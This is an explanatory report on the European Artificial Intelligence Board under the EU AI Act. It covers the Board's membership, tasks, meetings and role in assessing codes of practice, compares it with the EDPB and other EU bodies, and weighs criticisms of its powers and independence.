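# The European Artificial Intelligence Board: comparisons with other EU bodies and criticisms of its design and capacity

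## What is the European AI Board, and what may it decide?

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) is the body through which the 27 member states of the European Union coordinate their application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Each state sends one representative. The Board advises the European Commission and the member states, adopts opinions and recommendations, and helps the authorities that enforce the Act exchange information. It cannot fine a company or open an investigation, and national authorities do not have to follow its views. It first met on 10 September 2024, about six weeks after the Act entered into force, and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026.

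### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The rules for AI systems grow stricter with the risk. Some practices are illegal, "high-risk" systems (such as those used in recruitment or as safety parts of medical devices) are subject to heavy duties, and systems that generate synthetic content are subject to transparency duties. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks and go into many products. The duties for these models depend on their capabilities.

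These rules start at different times, which Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service lists in the briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025 and most other rules since August 2026. The high-risk rules come last, on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to those dates. So the largest part of the national authorities' work has yet to begin, and the Board has so far mostly been preparing for it.

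Enforcement is mainly national. In each member state a market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the private bodies that certify AI systems. One market surveillance authority also serves as the state's single point of contact for the public, other states and the EU.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, the Office has also had exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model, such as an AI developer's own chatbot, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and systems that police forces, border agencies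 or financial institutions provide. A national authority that suspects an infringement in the Office's areas can ask it to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Office can make that decision, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines, all without the Board's consent.

### Article 65: members, votes and secretariat

Article 65 of the Act establishes the Board. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state designates one representative for three years, renewable once. The representative must have enough national authority to contribute to the Board's tasks, act as the Board's contact point and promote consistency among the country's AI Act authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 149*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, a state may choose anyone from a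 public entity who has the relevant competences and powers, so the representative could be a ministry official rather than a regulator.

Two other participants have permanent seats but no vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection and the use of AI in the EU's own institutions, sits as an observer, and the AI Office attends every meeting. The Board may invite other authorities and experts case by case.

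One of the national representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office provides the secretariat, convenes meetings at the Chair's request and prepares the agenda. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure, which settle most practical questions, by a two-thirds majority.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted its first rules of procedure in September 2024. Each member state has one vote. The Board aims for consensus, but if any member asks for a formal vote, it decides by a simple majority of its members, or 14 of 27. In a written procedure, silence counts as agreement. The AI Office drafts the minutes and, in consultation with the Chair, the agenda. If at least three states make a reasoned request for an agenda item, the Office "should" add it. Members can change the agenda before adopting it at the start of each meeting. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have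 observer status. Participants are unpaid.

At its November 2026 meeting, the Board endorsed new rules that provide for an elected chair. The next meeting, the first under those rules, is expected in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

Much of the detailed work happens in sub-groups. Article 65 requires two standing ones, for market surveillance authorities and for notifying authorities. They matter more than their place in the hierarchy suggests because their members come from the enforcing authorities. The market surveillance sub-group also serves as the Act's "administrative cooperation group", a type of forum that EU product safety law already uses. Under the 2024 rules, it performs this role independently and can adopt its own recommendations. The Board can create other sub-groups and has done so for standards, general-purpose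 AI, regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new systems) and the overlap with medical device law. The AI Office chairs the sub-groups under the 2024 rules, although members may elect a co-chair.

Two other advisory bodies work alongside the Board, and their names are easily confused with it. Industry, civil society and academia advise the Commission and the Board through the Advisory Forum, whose representatives may attend the Board's sub-groups as observers when invited. The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who support enforcement, especially on general-purpose models. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission may then designate the model as presenting systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Member states can also call on the panel's experts, possibly for a fee.

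### Article 66: fifteen tasks and no power of decision

The Board's job is to advise and assist the Commission and the member states so that they apply the Act consistently and effectively. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* lists fifteen tasks, lettered (a) to (o), that the Board "may in particular" carry out. The 2026 amendments did not change the list. The tasks fall roughly into coordination, advice and opinions, though the Act itself does not group them.

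About half of the Board's listed tasks concern coordination. The Board helps national authorities coordinate, collects and shares expertise, and works towards similar administrative practice, for instance on sandboxes, tests in real-world conditions and exemptions from the normal certification procedure. It helps to develop common criteria and benchmarks, assesses what training national staff need, and cooperates with other EU bodies and with authorities outside the EU. It can also support joint market surveillance by authorities from several countries, but only with the agreement of the authorities concerned.

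The Board's advisory tasks cover the implementation of the Act, "in particular" enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, as well as guidance documents, AI literacy and international policy. In these tasks, it mostly advises the Commission on the Commission's own work.

The third group is the most formal. Under point (e), the Board can issue recommendations and written opinions on any matter relevant to the Act, even without a request. The subjects include codes of practice, Commission guidelines, technical standards, and possible changes to the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Board also gives the Commission opinions on qualified alerts, and receives member states' opinions on those alerts and reports on their enforcement experience.

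None of the Board's listed tasks lets it fine a company, investigate one or overrule a national authority. If two market surveillance authorities reach opposite conclusions about the same system, the Board can discuss the disagreement and publish an opinion, but both authorities may keep their positions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the comparable body in data protection, can issue binding decisions in some such disputes.

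A few other articles give the Board's views more weight than Article 66 alone would. The amended Act obliges the Board to adopt recommendations on AI literacy. The Commission must involve the Board when it writes guidelines, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses codes of practice or adopts guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. This means the Commission must consider the opinion seriously but need not follow it.

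### Ten meetings and six documents

The 2024 rules ask for at least two meetings a year. The European Commission lists two in 2024 and four in each of the following years:

| Year | Meetings |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 September, 10 December |
| 2025 | 24 March, 30 June, 24 October, 4 December |
| 2026 | 20 March, 11 June, 17 September, 18 November |

The minutes of the third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), show what the Board does at a meeting. Poland chaired, and the list of participants includes every member state except Romania. The representatives compared their plans for national governance, and some mentioned shortages of resources and technical expertise. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, presented a forthcoming action plan on AI. The AI Office reported on guidelines and on the third draft of a code of practice, and its safety team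 described recent technical developments. Several members wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods.

The Board made only modest decisions that day. By consensus, it agreed on joint communication and compliance support, approved the terms of reference of several sub-groups, created a new sub-group to review the Board's rules, and admitted an observer to the sandbox sub-group. It postponed a decision on whether the secretariats of two European Parliament committees could become observers.

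Minutes of this kind usually show outside readers what the Board discussed but not who disagreed with whom, because they attribute opinions to "several" members and never to a named country. At that same meeting, one member raised the issue of how detailed the minutes were, and the Board agreed that anyone who wanted a position on record would have to say so explicitly.

Later agendas cover both the AI Act and industrial policy. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the members discussed how to get companies to adopt AI, heard about the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, questioned the drafters of a second code of practice and endorsed three sub-group reports. In November the European Commission reported a session on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and a presentation by the EU's special envoy for industrial AI.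 Member states described their experience with sandboxes, AI literacy and prohibited practices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the Scientific Panel, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera, co-chair of the Advisory Forum, explained how their bodies might work with the Board.

The Commission's page on the Board lists six endorsed documents. One answers common questions about how the Act fits with the EU's rules on medical devices. Three come from the standards sub-group: a public explainer, a survey of where national delegations want additional or clearer standards, and an overview of standards work in international organisations. These four are useful groundwork, and none deals with a particular company or a contested national decision. The other two assess codes of practice, and with these the Board came closest to a decision with consequences for companies.

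### The two codes of practice

A code of practice is a voluntary document that gives companies practical ways to meet duties the Act states only in general terms. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first, on general-purpose AI, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the Board both found it adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The second code covers how to mark and label AI-generated content, including deepfakes. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) dates the Commission's positive assessment to 8 July 2026 and the Board's to 9 July.

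At that time the Act made the AI Office and the Board jointly responsible for assessment, so the Board's agreement had some legal importance. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatures to the second code were conditional on positive assessments from both the Commission and the Board. Without those assessments, following the code would have been less useful for demonstrating compliance.

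A company that signs an adequate code may rely on it to show how it meets its obligations. A company that does not sign breaks no rule, but it must show compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information. A presumption of conformity is a stronger protection, under which authorities start by assuming that a company complies. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards with official EU recognition, can create that presumption, so signing the code does not. For general-purpose models, this distinction has had little practical effect so far because the Commission had not even requested such standards by October 2026, as Marcelin notes in the European Parliament briefing.

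The Digital Omnibus then changed the procedure. The European Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, one day before the Board's second assessment, but it could enter into force only after publication, so the old rules still applied to that assessment. Only the Commission will assess the adequacy of future codes, and it must take utmost account of the Board's opinion. The Board keeps a role in monitoring whether the codes achieve their objectives. It also has influence during drafting. Member states commented on the transparency code through the Board, and the drafters incorporated those comments into the second draft. This influence is hard to measure from outside, and both of the Board's final assessments agreed with the Commission's.

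Critics of this arrangement make four main points. The Board has no legal personality, so it cannot make contracts or go to court in its own name. Its independence is limited because governments choose its members and the Commission runs its secretariat. The national authorities it depends on may lack the money and expertise to do their work. The Board also cannot settle disagreements between these authorities, so enforcement could differ between member states, even for the same AI system.

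## How does it compare with the European Data Protection Board and other EU coordination bodies?

When the EU leaves enforcement of a law to its member states, it often creates a board where national authorities meet. The table compares the AI Board with five other bodies, based on their founding laws. The EDPB applies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The European Board for Digital Services covers online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the European Data Innovation Board covers data sharing under the Data Governance Act. BEREC brings together European telecoms regulators, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) brings together bank supervisors.

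| Body | Legal personality | Members | Chair | Secretariat | Commission's role | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | No | One representative per member state | A national representative | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Attends without a vote, runs the secretariat | None |
| EDPB | Yes | Heads of the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS | A member, elected by the others | EDPS staff who answer to the EDPB's chair | Attends without a vote | Settles disputes between national authorities, takes urgent decisions |
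| European Board for Digital Services | No | National digital services coordinators | The Commission | The Commission | Chairs without a vote | None |
| European Data Innovation Board | No | National authorities, EU bodies, sector experts | The Commission | The Commission | Chairs and is a member | None |
| BEREC | No, but its support agency has it | Senior figures from the national telecoms regulators | A member, elected by the others | The BEREC Office, a separate EU agency | Attends without a vote | None of its own |
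| EBA | Yes | Heads of the national bank supervisors | A full-time chair, appointed by the Council | Its own staff | Attends without a vote | Settles disputes between supervisors, can address decisions to banks in limited cases |

Among these bodies, the AI Board is fairly ordinary and the EDPB is unusual. Four of the six cannot make binding decisions. The EBA can, as can its two sister agencies for securities markets and insurance, but they are full agencies with their own staff. The EDPB is closer to a committee of regulators, yet it can overrule one of its members.

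Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one "lead" authority, in the country where it has its main establishment. That authority, which for Meta and TikTok is the Irish Data Protection Commission, investigates and drafts a decision for the whole EU. The other authorities give up most of their control over the company, so they need a way to correct the lead authority when they think it has got a case wrong. The AI Act has no lead authority for ordinary AI systems. The Portuguese market surveillance authority, for example, can act against a system on the Portuguese market wherever the provider has its headquarters, so authorities have less need for a power to overrule one another.

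The AI Board most closely resembles the European Board for Digital Services, but under the AI Act it lacks two of that board's tools. Neither board can make binding decisions, and the Commission even chairs the Digital Services board. However, a national coordinator that does not follow the Digital Services board's opinions has to give reasons. If several coordinators suspect a platform of an infringement, that board can also ask the coordinator in the platform's home country to investigate, and it can refer the case to the Commission if the answer is late or unconvincing.

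### Staff, money and output

The EDPB has more resources than the AI Board, as well as more powers. It had 47 staff in 2025, including some in the EDPS's administrative services, and a budget of €8.823 million, according to its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026). The AI Board has no staff or budget of its own. The EDPB is not formally self-sufficient either, because the EDPS employs its staff and its money forms part of the EDPS budget. But these staff work only on the instructions of the EDPB's chair.

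In 2025 the EDPB adopted three new sets of guidelines, finalised a fourth and endorsed another jointly with the Commission. It also adopted two sets of recommendations and 29 opinions on measures that national authorities planned to take. The AI Board has endorsed six documents in a little over two years. Documents are a better measure than meetings, because the more than 500 meetings that the EDPB's secretariat organised in 2025 must have been largely working-level, while the AI Board's four a year are full meetings.

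Part of this difference is due to age. The EDPB has existed since 2018 and enforces a law that applies in full, while the AI Act's high-risk rules have yet to start. But some of the EDPB's work needs money and permanent staff regardless of when a law's rules take effect. It keeps a register of cross-border cases, which grew by 414 in 2025, and pays outside experts to write tools and training material for national authorities. It also coordinates a joint enforcement action every year. In 2025, 32 authorities took part, and 764 organisations answered questions about how they delete personal data on request. The AI Board may support joint actions too, but the national authorities would have to supply the staff.

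Even the EDPB considers itself understaffed. Isabelle Vereecken, who has run its secretariat since 2018, said in the same annual report that she would advise her earlier self to "start bigger".

The EDPS is a member of the EDPB and an observer on the AI Board, which EDPS (2026) describes as "an advisory and coordination body". The EDPS is also a full member of the AI Board's sub-group for market surveillance authorities.

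### A GDPR dispute: Meta's data transfers

The largest case to go through the EDPB's dispute procedure concerned Facebook. In a July 2020 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice identified risks to the rights of people whose personal data companies sent to the United States. Meta kept transferring data there under standard contracts. The Irish Data Protection Commission gives its account of what followed in *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*.

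The regulator opened its inquiry in August 2020, but litigation in the Irish High Court halted it until May 2021. In July 2022 the regulator sent a draft decision to its 47 counterparts (Germany has several, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also take part). The draft found the transfers unlawful and proposed that Meta suspend them, but it did not propose a fine.

All the authorities agreed that Meta had broken the law and should suspend the transfers. Four objected that Meta should also pay a fine, and two of them also wanted an order covering the data already in the United States. The Irish regulator thought suspension was enough and anything more would be disproportionate. When informal talks failed, the regulator had to refer the objections to the EDPB.

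The EDPB sided with the objectors on 13 April 2023. As the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) explains, it instructed the Irish regulator to impose a fine, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. It also told the regulator to order Meta to stop unlawfully processing the transferred data, including storing it in the United States, within six months. In its final decision on 12 May, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that time, and kept its own suspension order.

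So four of the 47 authorities turned a decision without a fine into one with a record fine. The EDPB could rule only on the points they had raised, so its decision did not deal with the suspension order, to which nobody had objected.

### An AI Act dispute: Articles 79 to 81

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has handled disagreements through the Union safeguard procedure, which comes from EU product safety law. The procedure has no equivalent of the EDPB's vote.

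Suppose the Dutch market surveillance authority finds that a call-centre tool infers employees' emotions from their voices. The Act prohibits such inference at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under Article 79, the authority orders the supplier to correct or withdraw the tool within at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond the Netherlands, the authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, as SpringLex's *Article 79* sets out. If the supplier does not comply, the authority provisionally bans the tool from the Dutch market and notifies the Commission and the other states, say on 1 March.

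Suppose the Austrian authority has looked at the same tool and thinks it measures only the quality of calls. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*, it has 30 days to object in a case about a prohibited practice, which here means until 31 March, and three months in any other case. The Commission can also start the procedure itself if it thinks the ban is contrary to EU law. It consults the Dutch authority and the supplier, then decides whether the ban is justified. The text on ai-act-law.eu gives it 60 days for prohibited practices and six months for everything else. The objection and decision periods both run from the original notification, so the Commission must decide by 30 April, and an objection on the last day leaves it only 30 days.

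If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state, including Austria, has to restrict the tool. If it finds the ban unjustified, the Dutch authority must lift it. If nobody objects in time, the ban counts as justified and the other states have to follow it. Article 80 covers related cases in which a provider claims that its system is not high-risk and the authority disagrees. If the provider refuses to correct the system, the case continues in the same way.

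The AI Board has no formal part in any of this.

In theory, this is quicker than the GDPR process, because the Dutch ban would apply in the Netherlands from the start. In the Meta case, more than nine months passed between the Irish draft and the EDPB's decision, and Meta faced no new restriction from the inquiry in the meantime.

The safeguard procedure is also narrower. Articles 79 to 81 let an authority object to a restriction that another authority has placed on an AI system. In practice, this will mostly happen when it thinks the other authority has been too strict, whereas the four objectors in the Meta case thought the Irish authority too lenient. Fines follow separate rules, so an authority that thinks another country has fined a company too little, or not at all, cannot take that complaint to the Commission under Article 81.

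### Does the Board need the missing power?

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) argues that the EDPB's power to settle disputes became critical for dealing with the Irish regulator's contentious decisions on large technology companies. Without a similar power for the AI Board, the paper argues, some member states could read the AI Act in "highly idiosyncratic fashions". Its main concern is biometric surveillance. The Act restricts remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by the police, but the paper warns that a government in a country where democracy is weakening could use it against legitimate protest while the national authority ignores it.

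The EDPB's record supports the point about Ireland. According to the EDPB's list of cases, companies or the Irish regulator had challenged eight of its binding decisions in court by the end of 2025, all concerning services of Meta or TikTok. The Irish regulator challenged three of them, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can settle disputes between national authorities, and its decision binds every member state. The 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), left this procedure unchanged but reduced the number of disputes that can arise. The AI Office is now the only enforcer for some systems, so national authorities have no enforcement decisions of their own to dispute in those cases. The Office can refuse a national authority's request to act, but it must take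 "utmost account" of the request and explain any refusal.

A national authority that does nothing is a harder problem. If a company sells the same product in several countries, the safeguard procedure still works fairly well, because only one authority needs to act. The Dutch ban in the example would extend to Austria even if the Austrian authority took no action. Here the AI Act may work better than the GDPR, under which the other authorities normally have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision.

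The procedure fails for police surveillance, the example that most concerns Novelli and colleagues. They are right about the gap, and it is widest here. The Act bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition in public places, but it does not ban the sale of the technology. An authority in a neighbouring country therefore has no banned product to take off its own market, and it has no jurisdiction over a foreign police force. If the home authority takes no measure, nobody has anything to object to and the Commission's 60 days never begin. The AI Office cannot step in either, because its exclusive competence does not cover AI systems that police forces provide, or systems that a police force buys and uses.

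It is much less clear that the EDPB's power to settle disputes would fill this gap. The EDPB usually uses that power when a lead authority has written a draft decision and others object, but an authority that fails to act writes no draft. Police use of personal data also falls mostly under a separate directive, which lets the EDPB give advice but not settle disputes. Copying the GDPR's dispute procedure into the AI Act would probably leave the facial recognition case unchanged.

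Dealing with a national authority that fails to act would require a different kind of power. The EBA, for example, can investigate a bank supervisor that has failed to apply EU law, and the digital services board can refer an unresponsive national coordinator to the Commission. Under the AI Act, the remaining remedy is for the Commission to take the member state to the Court of Justice in an infringement case, which often takes years.

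### What binding powers did not fix under the GDPR

The GDPR also offers evidence for the opposite view, that a board with binding powers does not make enforcement quick or consistent. Jacaranda FM's *Meta hit with record 1.2-billion-euro fine over EU data rules* reported that Max Schrems, the Austrian activist whose complaint led to the case, welcomed the fine but said it had taken "10 years of litigation against the Irish DPC". Schrems was the regulator's opponent in much of that litigation, and the courts caused some of the delay. Still, the EDPB could do little for most of that decade because it did not exist before 2018 and had no draft decision in the case to correct until 2022.

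In exceptional situations, the GDPR lets an authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months and then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. The EDPB used this power against Meta in 2023, over personalised advertising. The procedure does little for ordinary cases that stall with a lead authority.

A binding decision may not end a dispute either. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the data-transfer decision, and that case was still open when the EDPB published its annual report in 2026. Meta's 2022 challenge to another decision was also still open.

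Fines also remain very uneven. In 2025 national data protection authorities imposed about €1.16 billion in fines, 88% of it in Ireland and France. Ireland issued four fines worth €531 million, while Slovakia issued 542 worth less than €500,000 in total. These figures are weak evidence of lax enforcement because they depend heavily on where the largest companies have their headquarters, but they give little reason to think that the EDPB has produced uniform practice.

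Binding decisions are also rare. In 2025 the authorities completed 572 final decisions under the lead-authority system, and the EDPB had to settle none of them. The EDPB sees this as progress in building consensus. It could equally be that authorities compromise early because they know the EDPB might overrule them. In that case the power has an effect even when it isn't used, which would be a good argument for giving the AI Board a similar one.

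The EU responded to the GDPR's problems mainly with procedural changes. In November 2025 it adopted a regulation that harmonises parts of how authorities handle cross-border cases and sets new deadlines, which will apply from April 2027. The AI Act sets deadlines for companies to correct their systems, for authorities to object and for the Commission to settle the dispute, but none for a national authority to open a case.

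## Is the Board independent of the Commission and of national governments?

The AI Board's first rules of procedure describe it as "an independent advisory group". They also follow the Commission's standard rules for its expert groups, and the Board is listed in the Commission's register of those groups. Members are free to disagree with the Commission, but the Board seems to be administered much like a committee the Commission set up for its own use.

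### What legal personality would change

A body with legal personality can employ staff, sign contracts, manage money and go to court in its own name. The AI Act does not give the Board this status, so the Commission handles such matters for it. For example, the Board could not itself sign a contract for an independent study of a general-purpose model. Under the Board's 2024 rules, letters to the Board go to the AI Office. The Commission may refund travel costs for one person per member state, but only in exceptional cases and if it has the money.

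Legal personality would remove that obstacle, but Parliament and the Council would still have to approve a budget and posts. Even the EDPB, which has legal personality, depends on the EDPS for both.

Not much would change in court either. A legal person can normally ask the EU courts to annul a decision only if it directly affects that person's own legal position, so the Board could not sue the Commission merely for ignoring an opinion. Companies would have little reason to sue the Board, because the courts annul only acts that have legal effects and the Board's opinions are not binding. Companies do sue the EDPB, because some of its decisions are binding.

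Independence is separate from legal personality and depends on whether anyone else can tell a body what to conclude. The Commission's executive agencies, which run EU grant programmes, have legal personality, but the Commission appoints their directors and supervises their work. BEREC, the telecoms body, has no legal personality, but its members come from regulators that EU law protects from government instructions. Legal personality would let the AI Board sign contracts, but would not make it more independent if its members and secretariat stayed the same.

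### How the Commission lost the chair

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have given the Commission far more control over the Board. The Commission would have chaired the Board, whose members would have been the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the EDPS. The Board would have needed the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission would also have run the secretariat, according to Gross's *Proposal for AI Act* (2021), a Commission presentation to a Council working party. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) called this control "significant (if not excessive)" and criticised the Board's mandate as unclear.

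The data protection bodies' *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (EDPB and EDPS, 2021), published two months after the proposal, argued that a European AI body had to be independent of any political influence, and that the Commission's dominant role conflicted with this. The two bodies also wanted the Board to have real powers, such as choosing which national authority would enforce the law for a company active in more than half of the member states.

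Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the law, went further and proposed replacing the Board with an "AI Office" that had its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. The office would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council. Some conservative members of Parliament and some governments had resisted earlier ideas for an AI enforcement agency, as Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* notes. Even so, Parliament's position of June 2023 included an office that Digital Policy Alert describes as an independent EU body that would monitor compliance and coordinate joint investigations. Parliament approved the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial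 Intelligence Act*.

In the final negotiations, lawmakers kept the name "AI Office" but dropped the independent body. The AI Office is now part of the Commission, and under the definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, every reference to it in the Act means the Commission. The Board remained close to the Council's December 2022 proposal, with one representative per member state and a national chair.

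The final Act met some of the objections from 2021:

| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| Less Commission control of the Board | Mostly met: the Commission lost the chair, its seat as a member and its veto over the rules, but runs the secretariat |
| Power to act on its own initiative | Met |
| A say in changes to the high-risk list | Partly met: the Board can recommend changes |
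| Enforcement powers and a clear legal status | Not met: the Board only advises and has no legal personality |
| Power to choose a lead authority for companies active in most states | Not met |
| Completely independent national authorities | Partly met: they must act independently, but the Act does not expressly forbid government instructions |
| Data protection authorities as the national supervisors | Partly met, for sensitive areas such as policing and migration |
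| Observer status for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency | Not met: it has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum instead |

The final AI Act did more to limit the Commission's dominance of the Board than to limit political influence in general. Lawmakers removed the Commission as chair, but they also replaced the heads of supervisory authorities with representatives of the member states.

### Who sets the Board's agenda?

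The AI Office still does most of the work that shapes a meeting. It drafts the agenda and minutes, and proposes the terms of reference for the sub-groups it chairs. Under the 2024 rules, members receive documents seven days before a meeting, or three days in urgent cases if the Chair agrees, which is little time for a representative who has to consult several national authorities about a complicated draft. A written vote can take as little as five working days, and because silence counts as agreement, a text can pass with few members replying. A majority of members can stop a written vote and demand a meeting instead.

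The AI Office also has conflicting roles, because it enforces the rules for general-purpose models and prepares the papers when the Board advises on that enforcement. This conflict could soon matter. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Board could tell the Commission that it was doing too little, but the Board would probably depend on the AI Office for much of its information about the inquiry.

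However, the Commission has no vote, and members can change its draft agenda or adopt an opinion it did not request. A simple majority of members can also require the AI Office to convene a meeting. The Commission therefore cannot force the Board to approve anything or stop a majority of members from criticising it.

Some members have used this freedom to challenge the arrangement. In March 2025, the Board set up a review of the rules at one member's suggestion, according to the European Commission's minutes. That October, Austria proposed an overhaul that could have significantly reduced the Commission's influence, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*. It would have given the Board an elected chair, clarified the AI Office's role and changed how the Board made decisions and dealt with its working groups.

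The states then failed to agree on how to change the rules, according to *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The 2024 rules had given the Board until 1 January 2026 to settle how it would choose its chair, and the Board took until November to do so. On that account, disagreement among governments delayed the reform, regardless of the Commission's view.

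Under the new rules, which the Board endorsed on 18 November 2026, members will elect a chair for two years. Until now the chair has come from the country holding the rotating presidency of the EU Council, most recently Ireland. At the Board's recent pace, a two-year chair should lead about eight meetings, up from about two in a six-month term. That gives the chair enough time to learn the subject, follow up on requests and notice if the AI Office leaves any unanswered.

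The reform does not change Article 65, which only Parliament and the Council can amend, so the AI Office will still provide the Board's secretariat and prepare its agenda. Unlike the EDPB's chair, an elected chair of the AI Board will have no staff to instruct. The European Commission described only the change to the chair in its summary of the meeting, so it is unclear how much of the rest of Austria's plan was adopted.

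The Board's published documents contain no clear case of it opposing the Commission. Its agreement with the Commission on the two codes of practice proves little about its independence, because the codes may have been adequate. The Board has not published a critical opinion adopted on its own initiative, which would be much better evidence of independence.

### Representatives of states

The Board was never meant to be independent of national governments. Each member votes on behalf of a state, so a Dutch representative who follows the Dutch government's instructions is doing the job properly. The head of the Dutch data protection authority would break the GDPR by doing the same at the EDPB, because the GDPR forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone.

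The 2024 rules require outside experts and other invited participants to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, but exempt people who represent public authorities. Governments have interests too, since they want their own AI companies to succeed and they buy AI systems for the police, border control and welfare offices.

The European consumer organisation BEUC raised this problem in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), a letter to the Commission on behalf of 34 civil society organisations. The letter was about the authorities that enforce the Act, not the members of the Board. It warned that political pressure to lead in AI could discourage regulators from dealing with AI's harms. Its examples included two Italian agencies and Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out the government's policies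 for the digital public sector. BEUC asked the Commission to state that every market surveillance authority must be one "that cannot be instructed by the government".

The Danish example is good because the same agency would promote digital government and police some of its products. BEUC's legal argument is less certain. It relied on Article 70, which requires authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Parliament's 2023 amendments contained almost the same words, but also explicitly banned authorities from seeking or taking instructions from any body. The final Act left out that ban. A court could still decide that "independently" rules out political instructions, but a government could reply that lawmakers considered an explicit ban and chose not to include it. BEUC itself accepted that market surveillance authorities might be part of a ministry under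 other EU product safety laws.

In 2021, the EDPB and EDPS proposed avoiding this problem by making data protection authorities the national supervisors. These authorities are already independent by law. They also apply data protection law to AI systems, and the two bodies expected most systems covered by the Act to process personal data. Companies would also deal with one regulator instead of two.

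The EDPB returned to the subject in its Statement 3/2024, on the role of data protection authorities under the Act. That November, its chair reminded the AI Office of Article 74(8) in a letter, *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement* (Talus, 2024). For high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement, migration and justice, that article requires each member state to appoint either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. The Act therefore demands the most independence where the government itself is likely to be the user.

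The EDPB was arguing for more powers for its own members, so its argument calls for some caution. It is persuasive for a system that ranks job applicants or welfare claims, but weaker for AI that controls a lift or a machine tool, where the regulator mostly needs to understand product safety.

There are reasonable arguments for a Board made up of government representatives. The European Commission says the Board's work extends beyond regulation to national AI strategies, innovation policy and international partnerships. Governments decide these policies and fund the national authorities. A board of independent regulators could not commit a country to such policies or funding. The Board also does not decide individual cases, so a government that controls its representative cannot use the Board to protect a company or a police force from a fine.

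This defence is convincing for the Board's policy work, but less so for its advice on prohibited practices, since some of the prohibitions limit what governments may do. The sub-group of market surveillance authorities offers some protection because it can adopt its own recommendations. But an authority that takes orders from a minister adds little independence to the sub-group.

Government representatives have one advantage over independent experts in that they have the backing of a state when they disagree with the Commission. Austria's proposal is an example. Making the members more independent of their governments could therefore reduce their influence over the Commission.

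### The delayed Advisory Forum

If governments and the Commission dominate the Board, outside advice becomes more important. The Act provides for this advice through the Advisory Forum, whose members the Commission appoints. Applications closed in September 2025, but seven months later the Commission had not announced the members. Thirty organisations and five individuals, most of them academics, complained to the head of the AI Office on 29 April 2026 in a letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026).

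They wrote that, without the Forum, the AI Office and the Board were discussing matters such as high-risk classification mainly between themselves. To contribute, an outside group needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how the institutions worked, and groups representing the people most affected by AI often had neither.

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus 19 days later, so the Forum met too late to have any real influence on the largest revision of the Act so far. The Commission was responsible for the delay, and the Board could not appoint the Forum's members itself.

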